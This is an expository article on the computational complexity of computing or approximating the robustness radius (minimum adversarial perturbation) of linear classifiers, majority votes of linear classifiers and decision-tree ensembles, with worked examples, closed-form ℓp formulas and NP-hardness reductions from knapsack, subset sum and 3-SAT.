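# The complexity of computing the robustness radius of linear models, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbor classifiers

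## What the robustness radius is, and what it means to compute or approximate it

The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that changes the predicted class. Researchers use it to measure how easily an attacker can fool a model and to explain a model's decisions to the people they affect. How hard the radius is to compute depends on the kind of model. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the radius. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, computing it is intractable in the worst case. For nearest-neighbor classifiers, which take their labels from stored examples, the difficulty depends on the measure of distance and on how many stored examples vote.

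When the robustness radius is too hard to compute exactly, a fast algorithm might still approximate it to within a guaranteed factor. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this in general for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. This raises the question of whether the limitation is specific to neural networks.

### The definition

A classifier is a function c that takes an input x, here a list of n numbers called features, and returns a label. Most complexity results concern two labels, such as "accept" and "reject". Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the problem of evading such a classifier in one line:

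minimize d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here d is a distance and x′ ranges over all allowed inputs. The robustness radius at x is this minimum. If no allowed input gets the other label, the radius is infinite.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, give nearly the same definition, with two differences. They use an infimum instead of a minimum because there may be no closest input with a different label. For example, if there are differently labelled inputs at every distance above 1 but none at 1 or less, there is no minimum distance, but the infimum is 1, so the radius is 1. They also compare the perturbed input's label with the correct label instead of the model's original prediction, so an input that the model already misclassifies has radius zero. On correctly classified inputs, the two definitions agree.

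The distance is usually an ℓp norm of the change δ = x′ − x. For finite p ≥ 1, this norm is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). For example, the change (3, −4) has an ℓ1 norm of 7 (the sum of the absolute changes), an ℓ2 norm of 5 (the Euclidean length) and an ℓ∞ norm of 4 (the largest absolute change). The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changed coordinates, so here it is 2. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ does not double it.

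The choice of norm affects both the robustness radius and which differently labeled point is closest. For example, a classifier on the plane might reject the origin and accept only points where x₁ ≥ 3 or where both coordinates are at least 2. The radius at the origin is the distance at which a ball growing around it first touches the accepted region. Under ℓ2 the ball is a disc, which first touches at (2, 2), at distance √8 ≈ 2.83. Under ℓ∞ it is a square, which touches at the same point, at distance 2. Under ℓ1 it is a diamond, which first touches at (3, 0), at distance 3, because (2, 2) is at distance 4. Under ℓ0, which counts the coordinates changed, the radius is 1 because increasing x₁ alone is enough to reach the accepted region.

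The set of allowed inputs matters too. If every feature is 0 or 1, the ℓ0 and ℓ1 distances both equal the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. The ℓ2 distance is its square root, so the same points are closest. The ℓ∞ radius is 1 whenever some input has the other label.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Two research communities study this minimization, mostly under other names. Security researchers call x′ an adversarial example and its distance from x the minimum adversarial perturbation. Researchers in explainable AI call x′ the closest counterfactual. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

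Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for an adversarial example and the search for a counterfactual explanation as the same constrained problem, which is to find the x′ nearest to x that the model puts in a different class. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". The early work on adversarial examples measured distance by ℓ2, while Wachter and colleagues preferred a weighted ℓ1 norm because it tends to concentrate the change in a few features. The choice of norm changes the distance function d but not the form of the problem.

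Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects to treating counterfactuals and adversarial examples as one concept. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, though it still has counterfactuals, such as the nearest picture of a 9 to a given picture of a 3. Freiesleben adds that an attacker can use a point that is merely close, while a counterfactual loses much of its explanatory value if it is not the closest.

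The objection is sound as a matter of definition, but it doesn't change the computational problem, because the true label doesn't appear in the minimization above. An algorithm that finds the closest differently labelled input does so whether or not the label there is correct, and a proof that no fast algorithm exists applies to both communities.

Some counterfactual methods drop the constraint and instead minimize the error in the model's output plus λ times the distance. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that a small enough λ recovers the constrained problem. But an approximation guarantee for the weighted sum does not necessarily hold for the distance, so it must be clear which of the two an approximation theorem concerns.

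### Existence, distance and approximation

"Can a computer find the radius?" covers several problems of different difficulty.

The existence question is whether the classifier gives the other label to any input, at any distance. The answer is trivially yes for a model known to produce both labels, but whether a model produces both may not be obvious from its description (its weights, its thresholds).

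The distance question is whether the classifier gives the other label to some input within a stated distance k. Artelt and colleagues discuss it under the name "minimum change required". Its yes-or-no form is convenient for complexity theory, and little is lost by asking it instead of asking for the radius. If the radius is known, comparing it with k answers the question. Conversely, the radius can be approximated by the standard bisection, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. One repeatedly asks the question at the midpoint of the interval that must contain the radius, and each answer rules out half of the interval. Twenty questions shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. With n features that are each 0 or 1, the radius is a whole number between 1 and n (or infinite), so roughly log₂ n questions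 determine it exactly.

The approximation question is whether a fast algorithm can come within a guaranteed factor of the radius. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if, on every instance with true radius r, it returns a number between r and αr. Weng and colleagues define the ratio for lower bounds, where the answer lies between r/α and r. Multiplying such an answer by α gives a number between r and αr, so the two conventions are interchangeable. The ratio may be constant or grow with the size of the model.

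An algorithm that approximates the radius within any finite ratio, however large, must return a finite number when a differently labelled input exists and infinity when none does, so its output answers the existence question. If the existence question is intractable for a class of models, approximation is too. If only the distance question is intractable, approximation may still be possible. Weng and colleagues give MAX-CUT as a familiar example of a problem that is hard to solve exactly but can be approximated. It asks for a split of a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. No fast algorithm solves it exactly unless a central conjecture of the field is false, but a simple fast algorithm always achieves at least half the maximum.

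### What "intractable" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. Here that input includes the description of the model as well as the point x. Trying every possible input to the model is not a polynomial-time algorithm. For example, a model with 100 features that are each 0 or 1 has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰.

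The class P contains the yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The distance question is in NP for the models considered here because the altered input x′ serves as the proof. Running the classifier on x′ and measuring the distance takes polynomial time, though finding x′ may take longer.

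A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Combining the translation with a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Reductions can be chained, so a single reduction from a known NP-hard problem shows that a new problem is NP-hard.

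Translating the distance question into an integer program shows only that it is no harder than integer programming. To prove that it is hard, one has to start from a problem already known to be hard and encode it in a classifier. Suppose, for instance, that some class of models can compactly represent any list of logical conditions, accepting exactly the inputs that meet them all. Then a fast algorithm for the existence question would also decide whether all the conditions can be met at once, which is NP-complete even when each condition has only three alternatives.

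If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, P would equal NP. NP-hardness results for the radius therefore rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026), but as of December 2026 nobody has settled the question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

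Four known hard problems supply the reductions for the models in question.

- *3-SAT.* Given true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three alternatives such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the list, while the number of assignments doubles with each added variable.
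- *Knapsack.* Given items with weights and values, decide whether some selection stays within a weight limit and still reaches a target value. The difficulty comes from large numbers: when the weights are small integers, an algorithm that fills in a table solves the problem quickly.
- *Set cover.* Given a collection of sets, find the fewest whose union contains every element. Repeatedly taking the set with the most uncovered elements comes within a factor of about ln n for n elements, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.
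- *Clique.* Given a network and a number k, decide whether some k nodes are all linked to one another. Fortnow's example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

### Bounds from below and from above

In practice, people often settle for bounds on the radius. A certified lower bound is a distance within which the label provably cannot change. An attack upper bound is the distance to a differently labelled input that an attack has found. The radius lies between the two bounds, which can be far apart even when both are correct.

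Correct bounds can be far from the radius, as a one-feature model shows. The model accepts when its score is positive, and the score at x is 1. To the left of x, the score falls by 0.1 per unit and reaches zero at distance 10, which is the radius. To the right, the score only rises, in one stretch by as much as 10 per unit. A common type of certificate uses only the steepest slope anywhere, known as the Lipschitz constant. Because the score changes by at most 10 per unit, it cannot fall from 1 to 0 in less than 0.1 units, so the certified lower bound is 0.1. A careless attack that jumps 40 units to the left, finds a rejected input and stops gives an upper bound of 40. If the steep stretch on the right had slope 1,000, the certified bound would drop to 0.001, but the radius would still be 10.

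A valid bound therefore doesn't guarantee an approximation ratio. It is certain to lie on the correct side of the radius, but a ratio also limits in advance how far it can be from the radius on every instance. A lower and an upper bound together do limit the error on a single instance. If the lower bound is 2 and the upper bound is 6, the upper bound is at most three times the radius. But we learn this factor only after running both methods, and it may be 400 on the next input.

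Measured gaps are often moderate. On networks small enough for an exact solver, Weng and colleagues found that their certified bounds were 2 to 3 times smaller than the true radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which covers models that predict a number instead of a class, reports that the radii found by search were on average 3.4 times the certified ones over 82 test inputs. A search yields only an upper bound on the true radius, so some unknown part of this second gap may come from the search.

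The same uncertainty affects attacks in general. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that when standard attacks fail against a model, the usual evaluation does not show whether the model is robust or the attacks are weak. They score each attack against the best result from a large pool of attacks. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but an attack can get a perfect score even if every attack in the pool misses the closest adversarial example.

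### Hardness concerns the worst case

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness theorem implies that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some instances of the problem. It does not show that any particular trained model is difficult, and the instances that a reduction builds may look nothing like what training produces. After proving hardness for tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles produced by common learning methods may still be easy to evade in practice. Fortnow likewise observes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work fine on the problems people care about.

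Special structure can remove the difficulty. Massena and colleagues certify models that label every pixel of an image, and they need to know how many of those labels an attacker could flip with a given budget. This is a knapsack problem, but every pixel counts the same, so choosing the pixels that need the least budget first gives the optimum.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard, yet in its experiments heuristic attacks estimated the distance to the decision boundary very reliably. These findings are compatible because the proof concerns the worst case over all ReLU networks, while the experiments sampled trained ones. Exact methods can still be slow on real models. Weng and colleagues cite a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units on which exact verification of a single input could take a few hours.

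## Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each input x a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of fixed weights, one per feature, b is a constant and w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. We say it accepts x if the score is at least zero and rejects x otherwise. Many spam filters have this form. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) list naive Bayes models, maximum entropy models and support vector machines with linear kernels as examples.

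The inputs with score zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. The robustness radius is the distance from x to that boundary. For Euclidean distance, the point-to-plane formula taught in school gives this radius, and the formula generalizes to every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

### The formula and the change that attains it

Suppose the classifier accepts x with a positive score. Because f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ, a change δ reaches the boundary only if w·δ is −f(x) or lower. Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given size can move the score:

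|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p

Here q is the dual exponent of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The exponent 2 is its own dual, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. When p = ∞ and no feature moves by more than t, the i-th term of w·δ is at most |wᵢ|t in absolute value, so the sum is at most t‖w‖₁.

Any change that alters the label has |w·δ| ≥ |f(x)|. Putting this into the inequality and dividing by ‖w‖_q gives

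‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

So far this is only a lower bound. It equals the radius if some change attains it, and for p > 1 the following one does:

δᵢ = −f(x) · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖w‖_q)^q

- *It reaches the boundary.* Multiplying δᵢ by wᵢ gives −f(x)|wᵢ|^q / (‖w‖_q)^q. The sum of |wᵢ|^q over all features is (‖w‖_q)^q, so w·δ = −f(x).
- *It has the right size.* For finite p, the definition of q gives (q−1)p = q, so the sum of |δᵢ|^p is |f(x)|^p · (‖w‖_q)^q / (‖w‖_q)^(pq). Taking the p-th root leaves |f(x)| · (‖w‖_q)^(q/p − q), and q/p − q = −1. For p = ∞, every feature with a nonzero weight moves by exactly |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

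For p = 1, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary alters only the feature with the largest |wᵢ|, moving it by −f(x)/wᵢ. The size of this change is |f(x)| / ‖w‖∞.

The altered input has score exactly zero, which the classifier still accepts, but any further push in the same direction gets it rejected. Since the radius is an infimum, the formula is exact:

radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

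The argument for a rejected x is the same with the signs reversed. If all the weights are zero, the classifier gives every input the same label and the radius is infinite.

Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997; journal version in *Operations Research Letters*, 1999) gave an explicit formula for the point on a plane nearest to a given point, in any norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the ℓp case as a lemma, with the same minimizing change, and credits it to Melachrinoudis (1997). The formula applies to a fixed plane, whereas Mangasarian's own problem was to choose the plane that minimizes the total distance of the misclassified points from it. A related decision problem is NP-complete for every ℓp norm except ℓ1.

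### A worked example

Take w = (3, −4), b = 6 and x = (1, 1). The score is 3 − 4 + 6 = 5.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Radius | Change that attains it | Boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5/7 | (−5/7, 5/7) | (2/7, 12/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5/4 | (0, 5/4) | (1, 9/4) |

All three boundary points have score zero. The ℓ∞ change moves both features equally, and the ℓ1 change moves only the second, which has the larger weight. The ℓ0 radius is 1, as it is for any linear classifier with a nonzero weight and unrestricted features, because a large enough change to one feature with nonzero weight reaches the boundary.

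With many features, the radius differs much more from norm to norm. If a classifier has 10,000 weights, each 1 or −1, and its score at x is 50, the radius is 50 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.005 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius is so small because changing every feature by 0.005 can change the score by 10,000 × 0.005 = 50.

Some features may be harder to change than others. Lowd and Meek use a weighted ℓ1 distance in which each unit of change to feature i counts as aᵢ. The smallest successful attack again changes a single feature, the one with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because no other feature lowers the score more per unit of weighted distance. They also show that an attacker who cannot see the classifier's weights, but can submit inputs and observe the labels, can find an attack within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum distance using a polynomial number of queries.

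A linear classifier can be trained directly for a large radius. Training a support vector machine involves searching for two parallel planes that separate the classes and are as far apart as possible. *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming* (Mangasarian, 2003) gives the distance between the planes w·x = γ + 1 and w·x = γ − 1 as 2/‖w‖_q, where γ sets their position. For example, penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the weights increases the ℓ∞ distance between the planes.

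### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear model computes one score per class, fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, and predicts the class with the highest. Number the classes so that the prediction at x is class 1. Class j catches up when f₁ − fⱼ falls to zero. This difference is itself a linear score, with weights w₁ − wⱼ, so the two-class formula gives the distance at which it happens. The prediction changes as soon as any rival overtakes class 1, which makes the radius the smallest of these distances:

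radius = minimum over j ≠ 1 of (f₁(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖_q

The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose three classes have scores 5, 4 and 3, and the dual norm of the weight difference from the top class is 0.5 for the second class and 4 for the third. The boundary with the second class is then at distance 1/0.5 = 2, and the boundary with the third is at distance 2/4 = 0.5.

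Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) obtain this formula in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* as a special case of a Lipschitz-type certified lower bound on the radius. The bound holds for any classifier with differentiable scores and uses the steepest slope near x instead of the steepest slope anywhere. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so the bound equals the radius for linear classifiers.

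### Inputs confined to a box

Real features often have limits. Pixel brightness, for example, usually runs from 0 to 1. The nearest point on the boundary may lie outside these limits, in which case the true radius is larger than the formula's value.

In the worked example, suppose both features must lie between 0 and 2. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions stay within this range, but the ℓ1 solution would raise the second feature to 2.25. The smallest allowed ℓ1 change raises the second feature to 2, which lowers the score by 4, and lowers the first feature by 1/3, which lowers the score by the remaining 1. The ℓ1 radius grows from 5/4 to 4/3. If both features must instead lie between 0 and 1, the lowest possible score is 2, at (0, 1), so the radius is infinite in every norm.

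The problem is now to minimize ‖δ‖_p subject to w·δ ≤ −f(x) and lower and upper limits on each δᵢ. This is a convex program because the objective is a norm and the constraints are linear inequalities. Every local minimum is therefore global, and efficient solvers exist. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes that the limits on δᵢ rule out a closed formula but that the dual problem has a single variable. For p = 1, 2 and ∞, Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms that run in time proportional to n log n, most of it spent sorting.

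- *ℓ1:* push the feature with the largest |wᵢ| towards its limit in the helpful direction, then the next largest, and stop partway through the feature that completes the required fall in score.
- *ℓ∞:* let every feature move by up to t in its helpful direction, or as far as its limit allows, and find the smallest t that suffices.
- *ℓ2:* move each feature by −λwᵢ, cut off at its limit, and find the λ at which the score reaches zero.

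A model with many classes doesn't need a box-constrained distance computation for every rival class. The constraint can never decrease a distance, so *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* sorts the candidate boundaries by their unconstrained distances, which the simple formula gives, and computes the constrained distances in that order. The search stops once the smallest constrained distance found so far is smaller than the next unconstrained one. The paper studies networks that are linear on each of many regions, and including the box constraint raised their certified lower bounds by 20% on average.

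### Yes-or-no features

If every feature is 0 or 1, the allowed inputs are isolated points and convexity no longer helps, but a greedy algorithm still finds the exact radius under Hamming distance. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves this for perceptrons, its name for the linear classifiers above.

Let x be an accepted input. Flipping feature i lowers the score by its gain gᵢ, where gᵢ = wᵢ if xᵢ = 1 and gᵢ = −wᵢ if xᵢ = 0. The algorithm flips the features with positive gain, in decreasing order of gain, until the score is negative. The number of flips is the radius. If the score is still nonnegative after all these flips, no input gets the other label.

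This holds because gains add up, so no set of k flips lowers the score by more than the k flips with the largest gains. If any set of k flips changes the label, the k flips with the largest gains also change it.

For example, let w = (3, −5, −2), b = 5 and x = (1, 0, 1), so the score is 6. The gains are 3, 5 and −2. Flipping the second feature lowers the score to 1, and then flipping the first lowers it to −2, so the radius is 2. The ℓ1 algorithm for a box would also change the second feature by 1, but it would then change the first by only 1/3, for a total of 4/3. In general, the Hamming radius is the boxed ℓ1 radius rounded up, except for ties at score zero.

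The greedy algorithm relies on each flip having a fixed gain, but the gain is no longer fixed when several linear models vote. Even for a single linear model, related problems are hard. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given 0/1 feature affects the label of any input. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the accepted inputs with some features held fixed is as hard as counting the solutions of a knapsack problem. According to the survey by Artelt and colleagues, Amir and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding the closest counterfactual of a perceptron becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also pass a plausibility test, which may be a ReLU network.

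### Unequal costs and the knapsack problem

Hamming distance charges the same for every flip. A spammer would not, since deleting the product's name hurts the sales pitch more than deleting most other words. Let flipping feature i cost cᵢ > 0, and let m be the margin, meaning the amount by which the score has to fall. The cheapest way to change the label is the set S of flips that solves

minimize the sum of cᵢ over S, subject to the sum of gᵢ over S being at least m

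Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published this program in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) for a spammer facing a naive Bayes filter, in a slightly more general form that allows features with more than two values. They note that it is NP-hard because the knapsack problem reduces to it.

The reduction starts from a knapsack instance with whole-number values vᵢ, a weight for each item, a target value V ≥ 1 and a weight limit L. It builds a linear classifier with wᵢ = −vᵢ and b = V − 1, sets x to all zeros, and defines the distance from x to another input as the total weight of the items whose features are flipped. The score at x is V − 1, so the classifier accepts it. Flipping a set S changes the score to V − 1 minus the total value of S, which is negative exactly when that total is at least V. An input with the other label therefore exists within distance L exactly when some selection of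 items solves the knapsack instance.

The problem is hard because it combines unequal costs with all-or-nothing flips. If the features could vary continuously without limits, it would be enough to change Lowd and Meek's single best feature. The greedy algorithm would solve the problem if all costs were equal.

Greedy rules can do very badly here. Suppose the margin is 10 and there are three possible flips:

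| Flip | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 200 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Choosing by largest gain selects B, for a cost of 200. Choosing by the best ratio of gain to cost selects A and then B, for a cost of 201. The minimum cost is 2, achieved by selecting A and C. Raising B's gain and cost together makes the cost under both rules arbitrarily large relative to the minimum.

The best ratio does give a certified lower bound on the cost. If no flip gains more than ρ per unit of cost, then gaining m costs at least m/ρ, which is 10/9 in this example. Dalvi and colleagues use this bound to skip emails that a spammer could not disguise within the allowed cost.

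### Approximating the cheapest change within 1 + ε

A standard rounding technique for knapsack problems finds a solution within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost in polynomial time. It builds on an exact method for small whole-number costs.

Keep only the features with positive gains, and let n be their number. If all their gains together fall short of m, no set of flips changes the label, and the algorithm returns infinity. Otherwise, let G(i, t) be the largest total gain available from the first i features at a cost of at most t. With no features the gain is zero, so G(0, t) = 0. Each further feature is either left alone or flipped:

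G(i, t) = the larger of G(i−1, t) and gᵢ + G(i−1, t − cᵢ)

The second option is available only if cᵢ ≤ t. Filling in the table row by row takes one step per entry, and the minimum cost is the smallest t with G(n, t) ≥ m. However, if the costs have 30 digits, the table needs about 10³⁰ columns, even though the input is short.

The remedy is to round the costs to a coarser unit. Let T be a minimum-cost set of features that changes the label, OPT its cost, and C the largest single cost in T. The right unit depends on OPT, which is unknown, so the algorithm guesses C. There are at most n candidates for C, one for each feature, and the algorithm performs the following steps for each candidate.

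1. Discard every feature that costs more than C.
2. Set the unit to K = εC/n and replace each cost cᵢ by rᵢ, which is cᵢ/K rounded up to a whole number.
3. Use the table to find a set S that reaches the margin at the smallest total rounded cost, if the remaining features can reach it.

The algorithm returns the set with the lowest true cost. Because it never rounds the gains, every set it considers changes the label, so the returned cost cannot be below OPT.

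The upper bound comes from the round in which the guess for C is correct. No feature in T costs more than C, so the first step of that round keeps all of T, and the following holds.

- The true cost of S is at most K times its rounded cost, since rᵢ ≥ cᵢ/K.
- The rounded cost of S is at most that of T, since S has the smallest rounded cost of all sets that reach the margin.
- K times the rounded cost of T is at most OPT + nK, since rounding up adds less than K for each of at most n features.
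- nK = εC, and C ≤ OPT because T contains a feature that costs C.

Together these give a true cost of at most OPT + εC ≤ (1 + ε)OPT.

Each rounded cost is at most n/ε, rounded up, so the table has n rows and about n²/ε columns. Filling the table once for each of the n guesses takes time that grows like n⁴/ε. With 100 features, a largest cost of 10 million and ε = 0.1, the rounding unit is 10,000 and each rounded cost is at most 1,000, so the table needs about 100,000 columns instead of up to a billion.

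It matters that the algorithm rounds the costs but keeps the gains exact. Dalvi and colleagues instead discretize the gains and tabulate the minimum cost of achieving each total gain. A fine enough grid makes their answer as precise as desired, but a grid fixed in advance gives no approximation ratio. In the example above, rounding the gains down to multiples of 2 reduces the total gain of flips A and C from 10 to 8, so the method chooses B at a cost of 200 when A and C would suffice at a cost of 2.

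Finding the minimum-cost label change for a linear classifier with 0/1 features is thus NP-hard, but approximating it is easy. This is possible because we can easily check whether any label change exists, by flipping every feature with a positive gain and seeing whether the label changes. The approximation scheme does not yield a fast exact algorithm. With whole-number costs, an ε below 1/OPT would give the exact answer, but the table would then have more than n² · OPT columns, and OPT can be exponential in the length of the input.

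## Votes of several linear classifiers

Suppose an odd number m of linear classifiers each vote "accept" or "reject", and the majority decides the label. The distance formula does not apply to this vote. It would apply if the members added up their scores, because the sum would be a linear classifier. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) treats such combinations as a security problem.

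In an example with three voters and two features, the first voter has score 1 − 0.01x₁ − x₂, the second has score 1 − 0.01x₁ + x₂, and the third accepts every input. All three accept the origin. The formula gives an ℓ2 distance of almost exactly 1 from the origin to each of the first two voters' boundaries. But a majority rejects an input only if both scores are negative there. The sum of the two scores is 2 − 0.02x₁, which is negative only if x₁ > 100, so the radius is 100. If we replace 0.01 by 0, the two boundaries become parallel, the first two voters never reject the same input, and the radius is infinite.

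The distances to the individual voters' boundaries still give a certified lower bound on the robustness radius. When all three voters accept, a perturbation smaller than the distance to the second-closest boundary cannot change the label. As the example shows, the true radius can be larger than this bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

### A fixed number of voters and real-valued features

Each voter divides the input space into two half-spaces. The inputs that produce a given pattern of votes, such as "reject, reject, accept", therefore form a polyhedron, which is a convex region with flat faces. With m voters there are at most 2^m such polyhedra, and the inputs with the other label are the union of some of them. The radius is the smallest of the distances to the polyhedra in this union, so we can compute it one polyhedron at a time.

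It is enough to choose which (m + 1)/2 voters must reject and leave the others free. For each choice, solve

minimize ‖δ‖_p subject to wᵢ·(x + δ) + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every chosen voter i

This is a convex program for every p ≥ 1, and limits on the features only add linear inequalities. Since rejection requires a strictly negative score, one must first use a linear program to check that all the chosen scores can be negative together. For example, a voter that rejects when x₁ > 0 and another that rejects when x₁ < 0 both have score zero at x₁ = 0, but they never both reject. The radius is the smallest of the minima.

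Three voters require 3 programs, five require 10, 21 require 352,716 and 101 require about 2 × 10²⁹. For any fixed number of voters m, the number of programs is constant, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

Perdomo and Singer (2019) published this count in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* for a slightly different defense, in which the defender picks one classifier at random for each input. With k labels and r linear classifiers, they divide the input space into kʳ convex regions and solve one quadratic program for each. They also prove that the attacker's problem becomes NP-complete when the number of classifiers grows.

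Their experiments on linear image classifiers suggest that the boundaries of trained voters point in different directions. The best attack aimed at a single classifier left some other classifier at least 99% accurate, even with an ℓ2 budget of 40. An attack on the average of the classifiers needed a budget of only 2.1 to reduce each one's accuracy to about 17%.

### When one vote is enough

The computation is much easier if a single rejection settles the matter. The accepted inputs then form one convex polyhedron, and to leave it we only need to cross one face. The rejected inputs are a union of half-spaces, so the radius at an accepted x is the smallest of the single-voter distances:

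radius = minimum over i of |wᵢ·x + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖_q

A vote of linear classifiers requires one evaluation of the formula per classifier. The formula for several classes has the same form because the region assigned to each class is a convex polyhedron with at most one face for each other class.

In the opposite direction, from a rejected input to an accepted one, all voters must accept the new input. One convex program finds the distance to the nearest such input, regardless of the number of voters. Under majority voting, the accepted and rejected regions can both be unions of many polyhedra, so neither shortcut is available.

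If the features are 0 or 1, finding the fewest flips that leave the accepted region is still easy, since the greedy algorithm handles each voter separately. Entering the region with the fewest flips is NP-hard even with two voters, for the same reason that majority votes are hard.

### Three voters and 0/1 features

The proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the given positive whole numbers z₁, …, zₙ add up to exactly a target T. Subset sum is the special case of the knapsack problem in which each item's weight equals its value and the weight limit equals the target value, and it is still NP-complete.

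Let xᵢ = 1 mean that zᵢ is chosen, so the chosen numbers add up to z·x. The three voters are:

- a linear classifier with score z·x − T, which votes "yes" when the sum is at least T
- a linear classifier with score T − z·x, which votes "yes" when the sum is at most T
- a linear classifier with zero weights and b = −1, which always votes "no".

| Sum of the chosen numbers | "At least T" | "At most T" | Constant | Majority |
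|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below T | no | yes | no | no |
| Exactly T | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Above T | yes | no | no | no |

The majority vote is "yes" exactly when the chosen numbers sum to T. At x = (0, …, 0) the sum is 0, which is below T, so the label is "no". Some input gets the other label if and only if the subset-sum instance has a solution. Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore NP-hard for three linear voters, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius within any finite ratio unless P = NP.

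For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 13. If T = 16, the closest differently labelled input corresponds to the subset {3, 13}, so the Hamming radius is 2. If T = 17, the radius is infinite because no subset sums to 17.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result with two voters. It counts a tie as acceptance, which has the same effect as adding a third voter that always accepts. One voter accepts when the sum is at most T − 1 and the other when it is at least T + 1, so exactly one accepts unless the sum is T, when both reject.

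The paper also states hardness for the distance question, but the proof has a small gap. It reduces from a version of subset sum that requires exactly k numbers, while the distance question allows k or fewer changes. For example, with k = 3 and a target of 13, no three of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 reach the target, but 13 alone does. The theorem still holds, because the distance question with k = n is the existence question.

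As in other knapsack problems, the difficulty comes from large weights. If m is fixed and the weights are small integers, we can compute the exact radius with a table that lists the fewest flips needed to reach each combination of the voters' scores. With 100 features, weights between −10 and 10, and two voters besides the constant one, each score changes by at most 1,000 in either direction, so the table has about 4 million entries.

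Small weights no longer help once the number of voters can grow. A voter can represent the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" by voting "yes" when x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. Take one such voter for each of c clauses and add c − 1 voters that always vote "no". A majority of the 2c − 1 voters votes "yes" only if all c clauses hold, so a fast algorithm for the existence question would solve 3-SAT. Bassan and colleagues use the same kind of padding to show that ensembles remain hard when every member has constant size.

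### A few linear models compared with a few trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Bassan and colleagues show that the distance question can be solved in polynomial time for a fixed number of trees with 0/1 features.

Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so an algorithm can try every combination of one leaf per tree and discard those that require some feature to be both 0 and 1. For each remaining combination, it counts the votes and the features that have to change to reach those leaves. With k trees of ℓ leaves each, there are ℓᵏ combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million, but ten such trees give 10²⁰.

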